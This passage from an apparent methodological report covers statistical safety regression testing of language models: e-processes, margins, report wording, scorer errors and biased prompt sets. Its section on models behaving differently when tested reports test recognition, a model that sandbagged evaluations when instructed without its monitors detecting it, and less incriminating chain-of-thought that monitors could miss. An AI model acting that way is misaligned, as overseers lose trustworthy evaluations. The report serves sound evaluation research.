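where X is the prompt's score from the sample-size formula (+1 for worse, −1 for better, 0 for no change). The stake λ, which the team sets before seeing the result, determines how much it bets. If the true loss is 5 points or more, the factor averages at most 1, so the team can't expect to make money. *Ville's inequality* then says that the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The team can check after every prompt and certify the condition as soon as it does.

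With a stake of 0.43, each prompt on which the models agree multiplies the wealth by 1.02. A prompt on which only the candidate is unsafe multiplies it by 0.59, and one on which only the baseline is unsafe multiplies it by 1.45. After the 248 Portuguese prompts, with the candidate worse on 15 and better on 10, the wealth would be about 1.8. Unless it had reached 20 earlier, the team would have to continue testing or keep the baseline.

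That stake is about the best choice for a harmless candidate with 10% discordance. The test certifies such a candidate within roughly 210 prompts half the time, but it needs about 385 prompts for an 80% chance of certification, compared with 248 for the fixed-size test. A poorly chosen stake slows the test but doesn't invalidate it. A candidate with a 5-point loss usually never reaches 20, so the team also needs to set a maximum number of prompts, after which it returns to the baseline.

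### The cost in CELEUS

*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to estimate the error rate of one fixed model, and stops when the 95% interval is at most 5 percentage points wide. It runs an e-process for every possible error rate, dividing the wealth between a bet that the true rate is higher and a bet that it is lower. The method rules out a rate when its wealth reaches 40, and the interval consists of the remaining rates. The threshold is 40, or 1/0.025, because half of the 5% error allowance is reserved for a separate correction for the difference between the pool of test items and the wider population.

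To save labels, the method uses a smaller model to predict the errors on unlabelled items. It samples more often from the items where those predictions seem least reliable, and weights the results to remove the bias this would otherwise cause. The table gives the median number of labels needed on three classification benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Plain e-process | CELEUS |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 6,889 | 3,156 |
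| MMLU (exam questions) | 8,144 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 15,336 | 5,840 |

CELEUS needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than the plain e-process. But a team that fixed its sample size in advance and checked the results only once would need at most about 1,540 labels with the normal approximation, or about 2,950 with Hoeffding's inequality, to get a confidence interval of the same width. Early stopping is therefore a poor choice for a team that can wait for the full result.

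The stronger argument for e-processes is that people check results before a test ends. In a synthetic test, intervals from Cer-Eval, an earlier method that uses the same data to group items and compute intervals, missed the true error rate 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS, which was within the 5% target.

Two features limit the method's use for safety suites. The population correction alone is 5 points wide for a pool of about 3,500 items, so a smaller pool can't reach the target unless the error rate is close to 0% or 100%. The method also needs the model's output on every item in the pool before it starts, so it saves on human labelling but not on running expensive agents. Using it for a regression test would also require replacing the single model's errors with paired differences.

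### Sequential tests for safety

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built an e-process that compares a changed model with its baseline. They removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning and scored the toxicity of the responses. A small neural network learned from earlier batches how to bet on the next one. For Llama 3 8B, the test flagged even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. It flagged unchanged models less than 5% of the time. The test only detects changes, so it does not certify a model that it never flags. It also reacts to any change in toxicity, including a decrease.

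Zhou and colleagues apply e-processes to audits in which a tester chooses each case based on earlier results. One e-process measures the evidence that the system fails on some sizeable group of inputs, and another measures the evidence that the tester's strategy will not find such a group. The tests sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. However, passing the audit shows that the system is safe across all such groups only if the tester would eventually have found any failing group, which few testers can guarantee.

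A developer can also use the method to decide when to stop looking for new problems. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, bound the probability that the next session will reveal a kind of failure not yet seen. The developer keeps testing until the bound falls below a chosen threshold. This bound covers all unseen kinds together, whereas Colombi and colleagues bound the probability of the most common one. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it was tighter than a standard bound corrected for repeated looks at the data. It leaves out kinds of failure that the developer has already seen, so a model with a frequent known fault can still have a low bound.

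After release, an e-process can monitor a single agent run. In *E-valuator* (2025), a checking model scores the run after each step, and the method raises an alarm when the scores so far are at least 20 times as likely in failed runs as in successful ones. This threshold limits the false-alarm rate to 5%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that when the method relies on a calibration sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability over the choice of that sample.

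## What an evaluation report should state

Few of the people who rely on a safety regression test will ever see its data. They read a sentence or two about the result, and the same data can support sentences of very different strength. Suppose that in the running example the team fixed a 5-point margin before testing and tested one candidate once. The detection test flagged none of the 20 conditions. Three of the results were:

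| Condition | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe | Observed loss | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 13 | 12 | 0.4 points | 3.7 points |
| Portuguese | 15 | 10 | 2.0 points | 5.3 points |
| Hindi | 17 | 9 | 3.2 points | 6.6 points |

The other 17 conditions had upper bounds below 5 points.

### Wording for four results

For Portuguese, the team can report a passed detection test:

> In Portuguese, our test did not flag the candidate. With 248 prompts and a 5% false-alarm rate, it had about 80% power to detect a loss of 5 percentage points. The observed loss was 2.0 points.

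The team can't shorten this to "the loss is below 5 points" or "we are 80% sure that there is no 5-point loss". Readers can't rule out smaller losses either, since the test would have flagged a 2.5-point loss only about a third of the time.

French met the margin, which supports a stronger statement:

> Before testing, we set 5 points as the largest acceptable loss in French. The observed loss was 0.4 points, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 3.7 points (normal approximation). The candidate meets the margin in French.

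This result does not show that the candidate is as safe as the baseline, or that either model is safe enough. It also applies only to French, and the team must report that it tested 19 other conditions. If the true loss were exactly 5 points in all 20 conditions, one would pass on average, and a report on that condition alone would look reassuring. The team should also name its method, because the simple exact method gives a bound of about 6.3 points for the same French counts, which exceeds the margin.

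For all the conditions together, the team reports the highest of the 20 bounds:

> With 95% confidence, the loss is below 6.6 points in every one of the 20 conditions listed in the appendix.

The team can't extend this statement to conditions outside the list. It also can't say that Hindi has the largest true loss, because Hindi only has the highest bound. If the team prints all 20 bounds beside the statement, it should add that each bound holds separately with 95% confidence, and that the bounds need a correction to hold jointly at that level.

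The Portuguese result is inconclusive when the team compares it with the margin:

> We could not show that the loss in Portuguese is below our 5-point margin. The observed loss was 2.0 points and the 95% upper bound was 5.3, so the data are compatible with both no loss and a loss of 5 points. We have not released the candidate.

An inconclusive result is not evidence that the candidate is unsafe, and it doesn't justify retesting until the candidate passes. If the team thinks the true loss is about 2 points, it can plan one new test with 687 fresh prompts, which would give a candidate with that loss an 80% chance of meeting the margin.

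The passed detection test and the inconclusive result come from the same 248 Portuguese prompts. A team that chooses its wording after seeing the data will be tempted to report only the passed test, so it should decide beforehand which test the release depends on.

### Rewriting "no regression found"

"No regression found" would be a true summary of this evaluation. A fuller version reads very differently:

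> We compared the candidate with the baseline in 20 conditions, with 248 prompts in each. No condition showed a statistically significant loss, but our test would miss a 5-point loss in a given condition about 20% of the time and a 2.5-point loss about 66% of the time. With 95% confidence, the largest loss is below 6.6 points. The candidate did not meet our 5-point margin in Portuguese or Hindi.

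The baseline gave unsafe responses to 6.0% of prompts in Portuguese, so a loss at the 5.3-point bound would nearly double that rate. A manager could not tell this from the short version alone.

Developers use the short form too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its current flagship model, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on harmful requests that combine text and images. It reports a general improvement and adds that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". This is a detection claim about an observed loss. A bounding claim would be: "On *n* image prompts about hate, Astra's safe-response rate was *x* points lower than Sol's, and with 95% confidence the loss is below *y* points." If *n* is small, *y* could be large even though the loss is not significant.

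OpenAI also describes Astra as "on par with or better than" Sol across its safety evaluations. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that the model "performs comparably" to Opus 4.8 in areas such as child safety and user wellbeing. Nobody can test "on par" or "comparably" without a margin, because any two models are comparable if the margin is wide enough.

Anthropic is more specific about Claude Sonnet 5. It reports "a few minor regressions" from Sonnet 4.6 with harmful system prompts and with prefill, in which someone else writes the opening words of the model's reply. Customers who use prefill therefore know where to look, but they still need the loss in points to decide whether it is minor for their purposes.

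When a developer publishes intervals, readers can work out a bound themselves. In its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported that the model responded harmlessly to 98.76% (± 0.29) of policy-violating requests, compared with 97.27% (± 0.43) for Opus 4. If those are 95% intervals with independent errors, the difference of 1.5 points has a standard error of about 0.27, so Opus 4.1 was better by at least 1 point with 95% confidence. Anthropic ran these tests only in English, so the conclusion doesn't extend to Portuguese.

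For the Astra card, OpenAI computed 95% intervals on its fixed set of jailbreak prompts. When comparing two models, an interval for the paired difference would be more useful than separate intervals, because it is usually narrower and directly measures the change between them.

### What a reader needs to check the claim

A reader who wants to check the team's statements needs the following:

| Item | Entry for the running example |
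|---|---|
| Models | Exact versions of both, with system prompts, numerical precision and serving software |
| Conditions | All 20, with the reason for choosing each and the date of the choice |
| Margin | 5 points in every condition, with the date on which the team fixed it |
| Prompts and repeats | 248 separate requests per condition, one response from each model |
| Scorer | Version and instructions of the judge model, and its error rates against human labels |
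| Discordance | 25 of 248 prompts in Portuguese, and the count for every other condition |
| Observed losses | All 20, including improvements |
| Upper bounds | All 20, the highest one, and the method |
| Error rate | 5% per condition, with no correction because the candidate must pass in all of them |
| Candidates | One tested on these prompts, and the number compared earlier on development prompts |
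| Per-prompt results | An identifier, a prompt family and two scores for each prompt |

The entry for the models needs more than a product name. Singh compressed Llama 3.2 3B five times with GPTQ, changing only the random sample of calibration text, and accuracy on MMLU ranged over 6.4 points. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, the choice of sample alone could reverse the ranking of GPTQ and AWQ. "Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit GPTQ" therefore doesn't identify a single candidate, and a certificate for one compressed file doesn't cover another made the same way.

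A report should also state serving settings such as batching, which can change a model's answers. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, studied eight models with fewer than two billion parameters, at 16-bit precision and in two compressed forms. Under one form of compression, the 8-bit method LLM.int8(), a model's answer to a question could depend on which other questions were in the same batch. In the six models tested for this effect, rearranging the batches changed between 0.8% and 6.4% of answers, which was 57% to 119% of the number changed by compression. If a team runs its baseline and its 8-bit candidate in different batches, these flips add to the discordance, so the team should use the same batches for both and report them.

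Publishing per-prompt results is harder for safety tests than for mathematics questions, because harmful prompts and the responses to them can help attackers, and prompts that become public may end up in training data. The team can still publish the scores under anonymous identifiers and let an independent auditor read the text. At a minimum, it can report, for each condition, the number of prompts on which both models were safe, both were unsafe, only the candidate was unsafe, or only the baseline was unsafe. With 20 conditions, readers could use these 80 numbers to recompute every loss, discordance rate and bound above, but they couldn't check whether the prompts were independent or whether the scorer was right.

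Reports should also include dated corrections. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026, and on September 22 revised its results on a set of health evaluations after finding a misconfiguration. The card's change log records the revision, so anyone who relied on the earlier figures can see that they changed.

### The audit of compression claims

Singh checked how much of this information accompanies published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. The audit covered papers on compression methods, official model cards and vendors' documentation. It included 16 claims, after a 17th was dropped because its recorded quotation did not appear in the source.

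None of the 16 sources declared a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible" or "matches". The other six gave only a measured result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept. No source released item-by-item outputs for the tasks its claim was about, although three released them for other tasks. These outputs take up a few megabytes, and nobody outside the organisation can run the paired test without them.

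Sample size was less of a problem. Singh could not assess five claims because too little usable information was available, and for two of them, both among the most cited results in the field, the main evidence was a chart from which no one could extract numbers. Of the other 11, ten had enough items for a 2-point margin by Singh's calculation. The paper that introduced GPTQ had 1,838 items and needed 2,010, but even that result depends on the discordance rate, which Singh had to estimate because no source reported one. Like Singh's other sample sizes, these requirements are high enough only for a one-sided test, so some of the ten may be too small to show two-sided equivalence.

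Singh made an error during the audit that shows why it matters when the margin is set. Singh had used the largest difference each source reported as that source's margin, so the margins came from the results. This produced a count of four undersized evaluations, which stayed published for ten days. Singh then withdrew it, applied the same 2-point margin to every source, and counted one.

Sixteen sources are too few to show how common these omissions are across the field. Language-model agents extracted the information, and one person did all the checking. But readers can verify the main finding by looking for a margin in the sources.

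Singh proposes a reporting standard of five lines:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired test at that margin.
3. Report the discordance rate beside the net difference.
4. Give the number of items used and the number required.
5. Release the result for each item.

The paper applies these lines to its two compressed versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems. A conventional report would give only the two accuracies and leave readers to conclude that the versions are equivalent. Under the standard, the report also gives the number of items that changed between right and wrong, the number of items a 2-point margin requires, and a 95% interval for the difference, from −2.24 to +1.34 points. These additions needed no new experiment. However, the paper doesn't quite follow its own second line, because it gives no verdict from the equivalence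 test, which would use a 90% interval rather than a 95% one.

A safety team should adopt all five lines of the standard and add the upper bound and a description of the scorer, which the standard omits. Its paired test should be one-sided. For severe harms, the report should also bound the candidate's own rate of unsafe responses.

The standard's biggest gap is that it covers only one comparison at a time. A team could follow all five lines for French and never mention Hindi. To prevent this, the report has to list every condition tested, explain why the team chose those conditions, and give the highest upper bound among them. It also has to state how many candidates the team tried, because a correct paired test on the luckiest of 20 candidates would otherwise satisfy the standard.

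### Errors in the scorer

A confidence bound covers the error from sampling prompts. It does not account for scoring errors, which can be far larger than the bound allows. Singh tested a small model on mathematics problems, using software called an answer filter to extract the final answer from the model's text for comparison with the solution. Changing the filter moved the reported accuracy from 0.232 to 0.566, although the model's output stayed the same. If a team scored its baseline with one filter and its candidate with the other, it would find a 33-point change between two identical models.

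The case involves one model and one task, but it is an extreme example of a common problem. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the prompting procedure, the scoring rule, the threat under study and the sampling method, as well as on the model.

An error that affects both models equally does limited damage. Abbas and colleagues show this with a formula that they apply to refusals and that works equally well for unsafe responses. Let s be the share of unsafe responses that the scorer catches and c the share of safe responses that it correctly marks as safe, with subscript 0 for the baseline and 1 for the candidate. If L is the true loss and p₁ is the candidate's true unsafe rate, then on average

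**measured loss = (s₀ + c₀ − 1) × L + (s₁ − s₀) × p₁ − (c₁ − c₀) × (1 − p₁).**

If the scorer is equally accurate on both models, the last two terms are zero. The measured loss is then smaller than the true loss but has the same sign, if the scorer does better than chance. If the scorer's accuracy differs between the models, that difference can produce a false loss or hide a real one.

Suppose the candidate's true unsafe rate is 11% and the baseline's is 6%, a loss of 5 points. The scorer detects 90% of the baseline's unsafe responses but only half of the candidate's, because the candidate's harmful answers are more polite. The measured rates are then 5.5% for the candidate and 5.4% for the baseline, a loss of only 0.1 points. With 248 prompts, this candidate would meet the 5-point margin about 80% of the time instead of 5%. With 990 prompts, it would meet the margin almost every time.

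Scoring errors can also make a candidate look less safe than the baseline when it isn't. If both models have a true unsafe rate of 6%, but the scorer wrongly marks 1% of the baseline's safe responses and 4% of the candidate's as unsafe, the candidate appears 2.8 percentage points worse.

Abbas and colleagues measured this kind of error on 520 harmful requests. Their original scorer looked for 30 refusal phrases in the first 200 characters of a response. It missed refusals after a long introduction and refusals from one model family that used a curly apostrophe. On a sample that deliberately included such cases, it recognised only a third of the refusals that human annotators identified, and 60% on the rest of the sample. A corrected version recognised 80% of the refusals in the whole sample.

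Measured with the corrected scorer, compressing the models to 4 bits reduced refusals by 4.7 points. After calibrating the results against the human labels, the researchers estimated that refusals fell by 3.6 points and harmful responses rose by 2.6 points. All the automated scorers rated the compressed models as less safe, so the direction of the result is fairly secure. However, a team that reported the 4.7-point drop in refusals as the increase in harm would overstate that increase considerably.

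The calibrated estimate of the rise in harmful responses, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 3.5 points, depends on the assumption that, among responses the automated scorers treat alike, people would find the same share harmful before and after compression. If that share were 2.6 points lower after compression, the rise would disappear. The human labels are too few to rule this out, since they are consistent with a difference anywhere from −23 to +31 points. The two annotators also agreed only moderately before they settled their differences.

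For multiple-choice tests, the scoring rule can reverse a result, and an interval computed under one rule does not show how the result would change under another. The researchers compressed the model SmolLM2-1.7B to 4 bits and tested it on 2,000 questions that ask for the true answer rather than an invented one. Accuracy rose by 9.8 points when they scored each answer by its average probability per token, and by 0.8 points when they used the total probability. It fell by 13.6 points when the model had to choose a lettered option, and by 7.3 points when they averaged over both orders of the options. All but the 0.8-point change were statistically significant.

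Abbas and colleagues recommend checking the scorer against human labels and carrying its errors through to the final estimate. They add that labelling the responses whose scores changed would test their main assumption directly. This is practical in a regression test: the Portuguese condition has 25 discordant prompts, or 50 responses to read, and all 20 conditions together have about 1,000 responses. The readers shouldn't know which model wrote which response. They should also read the responses to a random sample of the prompts on which the scorer marked both models as safe, to look for harmful responses that it missed.

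### Prompts unlike real use

Kaur lists two requirements besides a large enough sample, and a confidence bound assumes that both are met. The test prompts must represent the inputs the model will receive in deployment, and good performance on them must carry over to prompts outside the test.

Safety suites often fail the first requirement by design. For the Astra card, OpenAI chose difficult conversations from real traffic because its existing models did not yet handle them well, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. For its fixed jailbreak tests, it used prompts from automated attackers instructed to break earlier GPT models, and it notes that lower scores for those models should therefore be expected.

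Prompts like these are useful for finding weaknesses, but they bias a comparison in favour of the new model. In the Portuguese part of the running example, the baseline responded unsafely to 15 prompts, and the candidate responded safely to 10 of those. If the team had tested only those 15 prompts, the unsafe rate would have dropped from 100% to 33%, even though the candidate's unsafe rate was 2 points higher than the baseline's over all 248 prompts.

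In *Path to Astra*, a post about the model's release, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for Sol. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But if OpenAI chose those prompts because they had worked against earlier models, that choice explains part of the gap. For its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. This guards against a model that has only learned the training attacks, but it doesn't remove any bias from choosing prompts that worked against older models.

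A regression test should draw its prompts without regard to how the baseline answered them. If the team also keeps a set of known failures, it should report the results on that set separately, as a check on whether the failures have been fixed, and exclude them from the bound on the loss.

### Models that behave differently when tested

All of these bounds also assume that the model treats a test prompt as it would treat the same prompt from a user. If the candidate recognises tests and behaves better during them, the team measures only its behaviour under test, and adding prompts of the same kind only makes that measurement more precise. Kaur argues formally that when a model adopts a single strategy for every situation it takes to be a test, no number of prompts can provide more evidence about the model than that strategy reveals.

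The main concern in a regression test is whether the candidate recognises tests more often than the baseline does. If both recognise them equally often, some of the distortion may cancel, but if a more capable candidate recognises them more often, the test understates the loss, and the scores may not show it.

Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded the discussion of limitations in the alignment section to explain that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. It refers readers to its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI also found that when researchers instructed Astra to underperform on evaluations, the model could do so without its monitors detecting it.

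One remedy is to test on tasks that resemble real work. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is better evidence about ordinary use than results from artificial prompts. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. If the monitors rely on that reasoning, they may catch a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour, so some of the drop in flags could come from missed cases.

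Standard errors don't capture this kind of doubt, so developers have to express it in words. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A safety regression report can express such doubt by stating, next to the bound, how the team checked whether the model recognized that it was being tested and what they found.

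### Official guidance and expiry dates

In their guidelines on non-inferiority, European and American drug regulators expect a sponsor to fix and justify a margin before a trial. Guidance on managing AI risk tends to be more general. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, summarises the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, as voluntary outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. According to Srivastava, such frameworks define what an organisation should achieve, but not how to decide from a test result whether to deploy. A developer could follow such a framework and still write "no regression found" without stating a margin.

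Financial supervision comes closer to regression testing. According to Srivastava, US guidance on model risk requires validation before use, continued monitoring and documented decisions about changes. However, the version that US regulators issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI.

Srivastava's proposal would add two useful entries to a safety regression report: the exact configuration each piece of evidence applies to, including prompts, tools and permissions, and the date that evidence expires. When one component changes, only the evidence that depends on it would lapse. Under the proposal, an unresolved result also can't be treated as safe, so the team could not treat Portuguese as safe. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the framework improves decisions, but both entries take little work to include. In the running example, the team could state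 that its bounds apply to the candidate with its current system prompt and lapse when that prompt changes.
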